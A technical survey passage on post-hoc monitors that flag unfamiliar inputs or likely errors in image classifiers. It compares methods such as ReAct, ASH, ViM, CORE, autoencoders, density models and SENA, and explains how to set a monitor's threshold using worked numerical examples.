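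Hubs are a known problem for nearest-neighbour search in spaces with many dimensions. These points appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, while "antihubs" appear among no point's neighbours, as *scikit-hubness* (2019) explains. *GICDM* (2026) measured this on ImageNet with features from DINOv2, the least affected of the image networks it examined. The top 1% of images appeared among others' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% never appeared. An unfamiliar image that lies close to a hub can seem close to the training data.

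Yang and colleagues blame hubs for an AUROC of 44.8% on a ViT, which is worse than guessing. Sample size also matters, because they had stored only 1% of the training images, about 13 per class, and the AUROC was 77.8% with the full training set. The choice of $k$ may also contribute, since with 13 images per class, any $k$ above 13 must include neighbours from another class. When Sun, Ming and colleagues kept 1% of the images for their ResNet-50, they also cut $k$ from 1000 to 10, and the miss rate hardly changed.

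Reducing the number of features does not help every network. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applied nearest neighbours to networks that label every part of an image. Using fewer features helped a ConvNeXt network considerably, but a ViT did best with its default number of features.

### Clipping extreme activations

In a ResNet-50, unfamiliar images tend to produce a few very high values among the penultimate-layer features. These values raise the logits and make the classifier overconfident. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) trace these high values to batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron with a mean and variance recorded during training. When they normalised with the mean and variance of the unfamiliar images instead, the high values disappeared. A deployed monitor cannot use this fix, because it would need a whole batch of images already identified as unfamiliar.

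ReAct simply clips every feature at a limit $c$ and computes the logits from the result:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Take a layer with four neurons, a class with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1.5) and a limit of 1:

| Image | Features | Logit | Features after clipping | Logit after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2) | 2.60 | (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0) | 2.30 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 6.0) | 9.65 | (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 1.0) | 2.15 |

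One extreme value gave the unfamiliar image by far the higher logit. Clipping removes most of that advantage and hardly affects the familiar image.

Sun, Guo and Li set $c$ so that 90% of the activations on familiar images fall below it, a percentage they chose using random noise images. On ImageNet, clipping at $c$ reduced the energy score's miss rate from 58.4% to 31.4%. When they set the percentage to 99% instead, the miss rate was 44.6%, and at 65% it was 74.6%, worse than without clipping. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate fell only from 35.6% to 32.9%. Clipping also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points, but the system can avoid this by using the original features for the prediction and the clipped ones only for the score.

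### Pruning activations and dropping weights

ASH, by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removes low activations instead of limiting high ones. It sets the lowest $p$ percent of an image's features to zero and then treats the rest in one of three ways. With $p = 50$, the unfamiliar vector (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 6.0) becomes:

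- **ASH-P:** (0, 0.8, 0, 6.0). The remaining values stay as they are.
- **ASH-B:** (0, 3.8, 0, 3.8). All remaining values become equal, and the total stays at 7.6.
- **ASH-S:** (0, 2.4, 0, 18.3). The remaining values grow by a factor of $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the totals before and after pruning.

ASH-S increases the extreme value, unlike ReAct, which reduces it. But its scaling factor is smaller for this vector (3.1) than for the familiar one in the table (5.6), whose activations are spread more evenly.

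In the same ResNet-50 test, ASH-P missed 50.3% of unfamiliar images, ASH-B 22.7% and ASH-S 22.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the remaining values. The best $p$ was 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S.

DICE (Sun and Li, 2021) drops weights from a copy of the final layer. For every neuron and class, it multiplies the weight by the neuron's average activation on the training data. It keeps the weights with the largest products and sets the others to zero. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1.5 for some class but an average activation of 0.1. Its average contribution to that class's logit is 0.15, so DICE may drop the weight. If DICE kept the weight, an unfamiliar image that raised the neuron's activation to 3 would add 4.5 to the logit.

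DICE reduced the miss rate on ImageNet from 58.4% to 34.8%, and to 27.3% when combined with ReAct. The share of dropped weights made little difference on CIFAR-100 until it came close to 99%.

Results like these depend heavily on the network. On the ViT and the Swin transformer that Yang and colleagues tested, ASH had AUROCs of 36.8% and 53.4%. They point out that ASH relies on the sparse activations of ReLU networks, whereas transformer features are spread much more evenly. Transformer features can also be negative, so the lowest values are not necessarily the inactive ones. ReAct worked on both transformers but failed on RepVGG, a convolutional network. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured an AUROC on RepVGG of 49% with clipping and 76% without.

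A reshaping method can give opposite results even on the same architecture. Müller and Hein tested ReAct on a ResNet-50 with different weights, which classified 81% of ImageNet images correctly, up from 75%. ReAct missed 99.4% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 31% in the earlier test. The two tests used partly different images, but not different enough to explain the increase. An engineer should therefore test a reshaping method on the exact weights the system will use.

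### ViM: the residual as an extra logit

A final layer that computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features ignores many directions of feature space. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds information from such directions to the logits:

1. Shift the origin of feature space so that the final layer needs no bias term.
2. Find the $D$ directions in which the training features have the largest spread. Together they form the main subspace.
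3. Measure the length of the new feature vector's component outside that subspace, the residual $r(x)$.
4. Multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, which makes the average result on training images equal to their average maximum logit. This is the virtual logit.
5. Add it to the real logits as an extra class and compute the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score, and a high value is suspicious.

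$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{\sum_i e^{z_i} + e^{\alpha r(x)}}$$

This score ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r(x)$ minus the energy score. With logits of (4, 1, 0) and $\alpha = 0.5$, a residual of 4 gives a score of 0.11 and a residual of 16 gives 0.98.

On BiT, a large convolutional network, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.9% for ViM, 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for energy alone. The gain depends on unfamiliar images having large residuals. ViM reached 98.9% on textures, whose average residual was 8.2. On photographs of unfamiliar species, whose average residual was 4.7, it reached 89.3% and ranked third. On a ViT, ViM scored only slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance, at 96.2% compared with 96.0%.

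### CORE: a direction for each class

ViM measures how long the residual is but not where it points. CORE, which Yang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the direction. It splits the features into a part parallel to the weight vector $w_{\hat{y}}$ of the predicted class and a remainder perpendicular to it:

$$h_\parallel = \frac{h \cdot w_{\hat{y}}}{\|w_{\hat{y}}\|^2}\, w_{\hat{y}}, \qquad h_\perp = h - h_\parallel$$

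The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's logit. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar images from one class tend to point in similar directions. The engineer stores the average direction for each class, and the monitor computes the cosine between the predicted class's stored direction and the new remainder. If the weight vector is (2, 0, 0), the feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) both give a logit of 6, but their remainders are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the stored direction is (0, 1, 0), the cosines are 1 and 0. CORE standardises this cosine and the energy score to the same scale and adds them, so a low sum is suspicious.

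The following AUROCs, in percent, are averages over eight unfamiliar datasets. The first three networks are convolutional and the last two are transformers.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
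| Nearest neighbours | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| ReAct | 80.4 | 75.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.7 |
| ASH | 80.8 | 77.4 | 83.7 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

CORE's main advantage is that it never did badly, though a sum of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores beat it on the two CIFAR-100 networks, with 87.7% and 85.1%. CORE also had a slight advantage in the ImageNet columns, because every method could use only 1% of the training images, and estimating an average direction takes less data than estimating a covariance matrix. With the full training set, its lead over the normalised Mahalanobis distance was 3.6 points on ResNet-50, 0.3 on ViT and 0.8 on Swin. At 95% acceptance, it missed between 37% and 73% of the unfamiliar images.

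The two parts of the score come from perpendicular components, so Yang and colleagues argue that they fail almost independently. This is only partly true, because the remainder can still affect the logits of the other classes, and energy depends on every class's logit. The correlation between the two parts was 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another. CORE is weak on near-OOD images. When the ResNet-18 received CIFAR-10 images, CORE reached 77.4% and energy alone reached 79.2%.

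### Which layer to use

Most of these methods use only the penultimate layer. The clearest support for this choice comes from ReAct, in which Sun, Guo and Li clipped the activations after each of the four blocks of a ResNet-50. The miss rates were 84.8%, 76.3%, 63.9% and 31.4%, from the first block to the last. Only clipping after the last block was better than no clipping. They explain that familiar and unfamiliar images can produce very similar activations in early layers.

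Wang and colleagues found that including lower layers of BiT cut the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC from 86.6% to 56%. Including lower layers may also explain some of the distance's worst published results. It has a miss rate of 87% in several of the ResNet-50 comparisons above, and Sun, Guo and Li describe the version they tested as needing a separately trained classifier, as the multi-layer version does.

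Other experiments favour earlier layers. On a CIFAR-10 network, Lee and colleagues often got better separation from lower layers than from the final features, for example on TinyImageNet. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) reports tests on medical images with artificial artefacts, in which the best layer changed with the type of artefact. Combining layers avoids having to pick one, but requires deciding how much each should count. Lee and colleagues had to learn a weight for each layer from validation examples. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a further correction that divides each layer's distance by its number of channels so that deep layers do not dominate the sum.

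The penultimate layer is therefore a reasonable default when the main threat is photographs of new classes. If the safety analysis lists artefacts, blur or sensor faults, earlier layers are worth testing on examples of those faults.

### What each monitor needs at run time

All these monitors need the penultimate features, so none of them works with a remote service that returns only probabilities. The memory figures below are for a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, at four bytes per number.

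| Monitor | Stored data | Memory | Needs final-layer weights | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, plain or normalised | Class means, inverse covariance | 25 MB | No | None |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus background mean and inverse covariance | 42 MB | No | None |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of the training images | 10.5 GB, or 105 MB for 1% | No | $k$, sample size |
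| ReAct | One limit | 4 bytes | Yes | Percentile |
| ASH | Nothing | None | Yes | Version, percentage |
| DICE | Mask for the weights | 0.3 MB | Yes | Share of weights dropped |
| ViM | Directions outside the subspace, $\alpha$ | 9 MB | Yes | Subspace dimension |
| CORE | One direction per class, four constants | 8 MB | Yes | None |

ASH is the only one of these monitors that can be prepared without training data. The Mahalanobis distance and CORE need images with class labels, while nearest neighbours, ReAct, DICE and ViM can use unlabelled ones.

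Sun, Ming and colleagues timed several scores on a ResNet-50. Classification with a softmax score took 7.0 milliseconds per image, nearest neighbours over the full training set took 10.3 and the Mahalanobis distance took 35.8. Much of the computation for the Mahalanobis distance is avoidable. Evaluating the formula separately for 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion multiplications per image. Multiplying the features and the class means by a square root of $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the Mahalanobis distance into a Euclidean distance. An engineer can transform the means in advance, which leaves about 6 million multiplications per image.

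## Monitors that read the input image or combine several signals

A monitor can also work from the input image alone. Engineers can build it without access to the classifier and keep it when they replace the classifier. They usually train a second model on the classifier's training images, then measure either how well that model reconstructs a new image or how probable the image is under it.

### Rebuilding the image

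An autoencoder is a network that squeezes an image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it from the few numbers that remain. Training on familiar images minimises the difference between original and copy, so the network usually copies other kinds of image badly. With encoder $e$ and decoder $g$, the score is the reconstruction error:

$$S_{\text{rec}}(x) = \|x - g(e(x))\|_2$$

Suppose images have only two pixels, and in every training image both pixels have the same brightness, between 0.2 and 0.8. A linear autoencoder can then describe an image by one number, the average brightness. It reconstructs (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.57. The image (1, 1) is brighter than any training image, but the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly, so the monitor accepts it. The error depends only on an image's distance from the line that contains the training images, not on its position along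 that line.

In *Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers*, Bui and Marks (2021) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits. Its average reconstruction error was 2.4 on new digits and 7.9 on pictures of clothing, on a scale from 0 to 28, where 28 means every pixel is wrong by the full difference between black and white. Digits and clothing are easy to tell apart, and they acknowledge that an unfamiliar image may happen to lie close to the surface on which the training images lie.

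ALOOC, the adversarially learned one-class classifier, adds a second network. Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, trained a reconstructor $R$ to restore images after adding noise $\eta$, and a discriminator $D$ to distinguish originals from restored images. The reconstructor tries to fool the discriminator while staying close to the original, so its loss has two parts:

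$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 - D(R(x+\eta))\big) + \lambda\,\|x - R(x+\eta)\|^2$$

At run time, the monitor computes $D(R(x))$, the discriminator's output on the reconstructed image, and flags the input as suspicious if the value is low. The reconstructor cleans up familiar images and distorts unfamiliar ones, which makes the two kinds easier for the discriminator to separate.

The benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues used ALOOC differently, with the reconstruction error as the score and each class's average training error as the threshold. If the errors are roughly symmetric around their average, this threshold rejects about half of the training images, which may explain many of ALOOC's false alarms in the benchmark. ALOOC also needs one model per class. At 2.3 MB each, the models for 43 traffic-sign classes took up 99 MB, while the classifier took up 4 MB.

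### Why unfamiliar images can have a higher density

A density model assigns each image a probability density $p(x)$, and a monitor can reject images whose density is low. One such model, a normalising flow, transforms an image by reversible steps into a vector $f(x)$ that should follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a Gaussian. The density is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

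where the second term corrects for how much the transformation stretches the space around $x$.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by its number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over the 3,072 colour values in each image, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A monitor that rejects low-density images would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 images rather than the house numbers.

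Flows trained on images of clothing also assigned higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, and two other types of density model had the same problem. Averaging five flows did not help. Single-colour images received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images, so the effect depends on which dataset is used for training.

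A one-dimensional Gaussian is enough to produce the effect. If the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, its average is −0.5 over the training data and −0.125 over unfamiliar data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25. The unfamiliar data have the higher density because they lie closer to the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues generalise this with a second-order approximation. For familiar data $p^*$ and unfamiliar data $q$ with the same mean $x_0$ and covariances $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$,

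$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right)$$

House-number images have average pixel values similar to CIFAR-10's but vary less, so in the paper's words they "sit inside" CIFAR-10. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, raised the density the model assigned to both datasets. The detailed derivation covers only flows that stretch space equally for every image, but ordinary flows also assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10.

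One repair divides the density by that of a second model, trained on perturbed images, to cancel what both models have in common. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports that how well this ratio separates CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers depends on the brightness of the house numbers. With one type of perturbation, the AUROC was 91% at normal brightness but 30% at a fifth of it. With blurring as the perturbation, it was 99.5% at a fifth of normal brightness and 31% at 1.8 times normal.

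### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that density is the wrong quantity even if the model is exact. If $p(x)$ is the density of familiar inputs, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is unfamiliar:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

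The familiar data determine only $p(x)$. The numerator depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and no amount of familiar data can supply it.

In one example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$ is then $e^{2x-2}$. The points −2 and 2 have the same familiar density, 0.054, but the ratio is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. A monitor that uses the exact familiar density cannot distinguish the two points, and its AUROC is 86%. A badly wrong model that places the familiar data far to the left ranks inputs as more unfamiliar the further right they lie. Its AUROC is 92%, the best possible result. If the unfamiliar mean were −2 instead, the same wrong model would have an AUROC of 8%.

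Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, every value has density 1. If brightness is squared, the squared value $y$ has density $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, so dark images look more familiar than bright ones, although the images are the same. The ratio of two densities for the same image does not change, because the conversion multiplies both by the same factor.

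Li and colleagues found the same conflict in practice. They trained flows of different sizes on photographs of faces, and the flows that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### What the image shows and what it cannot show

Despite these problems, an image monitor can directly measure changes that a hidden layer may no longer register. A classifier that recognises a dog in any light is insensitive to lighting, so its penultimate layer may retain little trace of a dimmed picture or a few dead pixels. Li and colleagues make the related point that a classifier's predictions are a poor signal for detecting such changes, because designers want the predictions to stay the same when they occur.

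The statistic or model a monitor uses determines which input changes it can detect. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, simple image statistics revealed light noise but barely changed under frosted blur. ALOOC's performance also varied widely in the benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues, where its Matthews correlation for traffic signs was 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog.

A monitor that reads only the image cannot react to the classifier's mistakes, because it gives an ordinary photograph of a dog the same score whether the classifier answers "dog" or "cat". In *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues tested one such monitor, SelfOracle, an autoencoder designed for driving video. On ordinary test images, across twelve pairs of classifier and dataset, it caught 14% of errors and rejected 7% of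 correct predictions. On the three CIFAR-10 classifiers, it caught 5% to 7% of errors and rejected 4% of correct predictions, hardly better than chance. For two driving networks, where consecutive frames differ little, it caught 77% and 81% of errors.

### Combining alarms

Combining an image monitor with one that reads activations or outputs can cover both kinds of fault, but the benefit depends on how often the monitors fail together. Suppose each monitor catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of correct predictions, and that they fail independently of one another:

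| Rule | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 60% | 5% |
| Two monitors, reject if either raises an alarm | 84% | 9.8% |
| Two monitors, reject if both do | 36% | 0.3% |
| Three monitors, reject if at least two do | 65% | 0.7% |

If the monitors always make the same mistakes, every rule gives the result of a single monitor.

An engineer can also put the monitors' scores on the same scale and add them, instead of combining their decisions. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the highest softmax probability. For some networks, the sum performed better than either score alone on texture photographs, but neither the sum nor ViM was consistently better on other unfamiliar images.

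### Letting the layers vote

SelfChecker++, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues developed, treats every layer as a separate classifier. Its construction has three steps:

1. For every layer and class, estimate the density of the training activations by placing a small Gaussian bump on each training example and averaging the bumps.
2. For each validation image, let every layer vote for the class with the highest density at its activations.
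3. For each class the classifier can predict, search for the combination of layers whose votes best detect errors on the validation images, as measured by F1.

At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if at least half of the selected layers vote against the prediction. A second vote, with separately chosen layers, can cancel the alarm or raise one that the first vote missed. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-100, this second vote cut the false-alarm rate from 13.4% to 7.1% but also lowered the share of errors caught from 84% to 81%.

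Selecting layers helped. On a 16-layer clothing classifier, without the second vote, the selected layers caught 51% of errors with a 3.5% false-alarm rate, while all layers together caught 33% with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. But the search has to choose among many combinations with few errors to guide the choice. Twenty layers allow over a million combinations, while a digit classifier with 99.5% accuracy makes only about 50 errors on 10,000 validation images, or five per class.

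Across the twelve pairs of classifier and dataset, SelfChecker++ caught 63% of ordinary errors and rejected 5.8% of correct predictions. Checking the layers took 26 to 43 milliseconds per image. Xiao and colleagues also tested it on adversarially altered images, which they had not used to choose the layers. It caught 70% of these on average, ranging from 40% to 85% depending on the dataset and attack. They did not test it on new classes.

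### SENA: a threshold from past errors

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, use both correct and wrong training predictions, but only the correct ones serve for comparison at run time. For each class, the engineer collects the penultimate activations of its training images and keeps the 10% of correctly classified ones that lie where the density is highest. The wrong predictions help set the threshold:

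1. Compute all distances between the stored correct activations, and from these to the activations of misclassified images of the class.
2. Find the range where the two sets of distances overlap.
3. Set the threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in that range.

If the distances between correct activations are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the distances from correct to wrong activations are 3, 5 and 8, the two sets overlap from 3 to 6. The distances 4 and 5 lie inside this overlap, so the threshold is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. At run time, SENA rejects a prediction if the average distance to the predicted class's stored activations exceeds the threshold.

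Each class's threshold is set using different errors from those it must catch at run time. A training image of a dog that the classifier labels "cat" affects the threshold for dogs, but at run time the monitor for cats checks such an image. Averaging distances also hides gaps between clusters, as class means do. In the earlier two-neuron example, the point (2.0, 1.5) has an average distance of 1.28 to the four training points, while each training point has an average distance of at least 1.79 to the others.

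Ferreira and colleagues built SENA from training data alone and tested it on 16 novel datasets, 16 changes of appearance and 6 attacks, so every test involved failures absent from its construction. They counted wrong predictions as the ones to reject. Some of the Matthews correlations were:

| Classifier and test | Box monitor | Highest softmax probability | SENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
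| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, changed brightness | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient attack | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| House numbers, rotation | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

SENA and the box monitor each came first in half of the novelty tests and half of the attacks. SENA led in only 4 of the 16 tests that changed the images' appearance, so using past errors gave it no general advantage over the box monitor. The softmax results depend partly on the threshold, which was set using predictions on the training data, where errors are rare.

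### Monitors trained on recorded failures

A monitor can also be a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise failures. This avoids the need for a formula that defines failure, but the training data must contain enough failures. ConfidNet, for example, learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, it caught 56% of ordinary errors. They attribute its limits to overfitting, since an accurate classifier makes few mistakes on its own training images.

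A monitor's results on ordinary errors may not carry over to other failures. DISSECTOR trains small classifiers on the hidden layers and checks whether they support the final prediction. On one digit network, it caught 61% of ordinary errors and SelfChecker++ caught 63%. Under four attacks on the same network, DISSECTOR caught between 1% and 21%, while SelfChecker++ caught between 40% and 73%. Xiao and colleagues chose DISSECTOR's threshold using ordinary validation images, and they attribute its poor results under attack to its sensitivity to that choice.

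A recent trained monitor comes from Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, published in July. It reads a ResNet-50 at five points and summarises the activations at each point in 112 numbers:

- 64 come from a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how rapidly the activations vary across the image.
- 32 come from wavelets, which measure variation at several scales.
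- 16 describe the distribution of the values, such as their mean and variance.

A small recurrent network reads the five summaries in order, forwards and backwards, and outputs a probability of failure. The monitor has 1.3 million parameters and takes 15 milliseconds per image, 13 of them for computing the summaries.

Arunan J started training with ordinary errors on CIFAR-10. After ten passes through the data, Arunan J added rotated, shifted and noisy images, then adversarial ones, and finished with a mixture of all three kinds. Three runs with different random starting values gave AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% and 96.2%. The average is 79.0%, but one of the three monitors did no better than chance. On a ResNet-18, the method reached 51.9%.

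The theory behind the monitor is also weakly supported. Arunan J proposes that the frequency content of activations changes more between layers when the network is about to fail. The measured change averaged 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 1, so this change alone would separate wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of about 54%. Removing the Fourier features raised the AUROC of the first run from 90.9% to 95.8%.

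The comparison with simpler scores is doubtful too. The highest softmax probability had an AUROC of 50.5%, no better than guessing, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 93% and Gogulapati 92% for errors on CIFAR-10. A gap this large suggests a problem with the test. The errors used to train and test the monitor both came from the validation set, and Arunan J describes no split between them, so the monitor may have been tested on images it was trained on.

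The reported detection results cover only ordinary errors, which were part of the monitor's training. They don't cover the shifted or adversarial images it was also trained on, or any kind of failure absent from its training. An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates why testing on new kinds of failure matters, although their method changes the classifier itself and so is not post-hoc. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

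## Setting the threshold

The threshold can matter as much as the score. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a Mahalanobis monitor with an AUROC of 85% accepted 55% of correct predictions with one threshold and 84% with another. In a box monitor, the margin by which engineers enlarge the boxes serves as the threshold.

### Accepting 95% of good inputs

Most papers fix the acceptance rate. The engineer computes the suspicion score of $n$ inputs that the monitor should accept and takes the smallest threshold that lets 95% of them pass:

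$$\tau = \inf\Big\{ s : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) \le s] \ge 0.95 \Big\}$$

With 2,000 scores, this is the 1,900th smallest. *DSDE* (2024) gives the mirror image for confidence scores, where the threshold is the 5% quantile.

The $n$ inputs are in-distribution images under the OOD target and correctly classified images under the OMS target. In both cases, they should not come from the classifier's training set, because a threshold based on training images would usually reject more than 5% of new images of the same kind.

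The rule needs no examples of errors or unfamiliar inputs. It fixes the false-alarm rate, and the miss rate then depends on the quality of the score.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, of which 500 are wrong. The monitor accepts 95% of the correct ones and catches 40% of the errors. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a better classifier with 50 errors.

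| | 500 errors | 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions rejected | 475 | 498 |
| Errors rejected | 200 | 20 |
| Total alarms | 675 | 518 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 30% | 3.9% |
| Errors accepted | 300 | 30 |
| Accuracy without the monitor | 95% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy among accepted predictions | 96.8% | 99.7% |

The better classifier makes a tenth as many errors, but the number of alarms falls by less than a quarter. There are 25 false alarms for every justified one, up from 2.4, even though the monitor is equally good in both columns. An engineer who expects few errors may therefore want the monitor to accept more than 95% of correct predictions, although it will then catch fewer errors.

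### Searching for the best F1 or g-mean

With labelled errors, an engineer can choose the threshold that gives the best balance between misses and false alarms. Dang and colleagues describe the standard exhaustive search:

1. Compute the score of every prediction in a tuning set and sort the scores.
2. Choose a metric, such as F1 or the g-mean.
3. Compute the metric with the threshold at each position in the sorted list.
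4. Keep the threshold with the best result.

The search is exhaustive because the monitor's decisions change only when the threshold passes one of the scores. Take six predictions: two correct ones with scores of 0.1 and 0.4, and four wrong ones with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. These are the results for four of the possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Errors rejected | Correct predictions rejected | F1 | g-mean |
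|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.2, and the g-mean is highest at 0.5. Rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.80 because most of these predictions are wrong. In a larger tuning set with 800 errors among 1,000 predictions, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89. A second monitor that catches 80% of the errors and accepts 80% of the correct predictions has an F1 of 0.86, so tuning on F1 would select the useless monitor. The g-mean is 0 for the monitor that rejects everything and 0.80 for the second monitor.

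### Chow's rule: comparing costs

F1 and the g-mean ignore what a miss or a rejection costs. Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), takes these costs into account. In the general form given by Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system rejects a prediction when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the cost of rejection. If every accepted error costs $c_e$ and every rejection costs $c_r$, the rule is

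$$\text{reject if } P(f(x) \neq \Omega(x) \mid x) > \frac{c_r}{c_e}$$

If an error is as bad as 50 unnecessary handovers to the driver, the monitor should reject any prediction with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If the softmax probabilities are accurate, it should therefore reject any prediction whose highest probability is below 0.98.

Whether a monitor is worth using also depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. In the example with 500 errors, the monitor makes 675 rejections to stop 200 errors, so it is worth using only if an error is more than 3.4 times as bad as a rejection. With 50 errors, an error must be more than 26 times as bad.

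Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities, and softmax probabilities are often too high. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. For scores that are not probabilities, such as distances, an engineer can estimate the chance of error from validation predictions with similar scores.

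Unfamiliar inputs cause a further problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a system that should reject both errors on familiar inputs and all unfamiliar inputs:

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\Big(1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

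Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the weight on rejecting a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the weight on accepting an unfamiliar one. The fraction compares how probable the input is under the unfamiliar and familiar distributions. Chow's rule is the special case $c_{\text{out}} = 0$.

With both weights at 0.1, the system should reject an input with a top probability of 0.90 if the density ratio exceeds 0.2, and an input with a top probability of 0.99 if the ratio exceeds 0.92. No single softmax threshold can reproduce this rule, because the required confidence depends on the density ratio. That ratio depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so engineers can only approximate it, for example with an OOD score.

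### Limiting the error rate among accepted predictions

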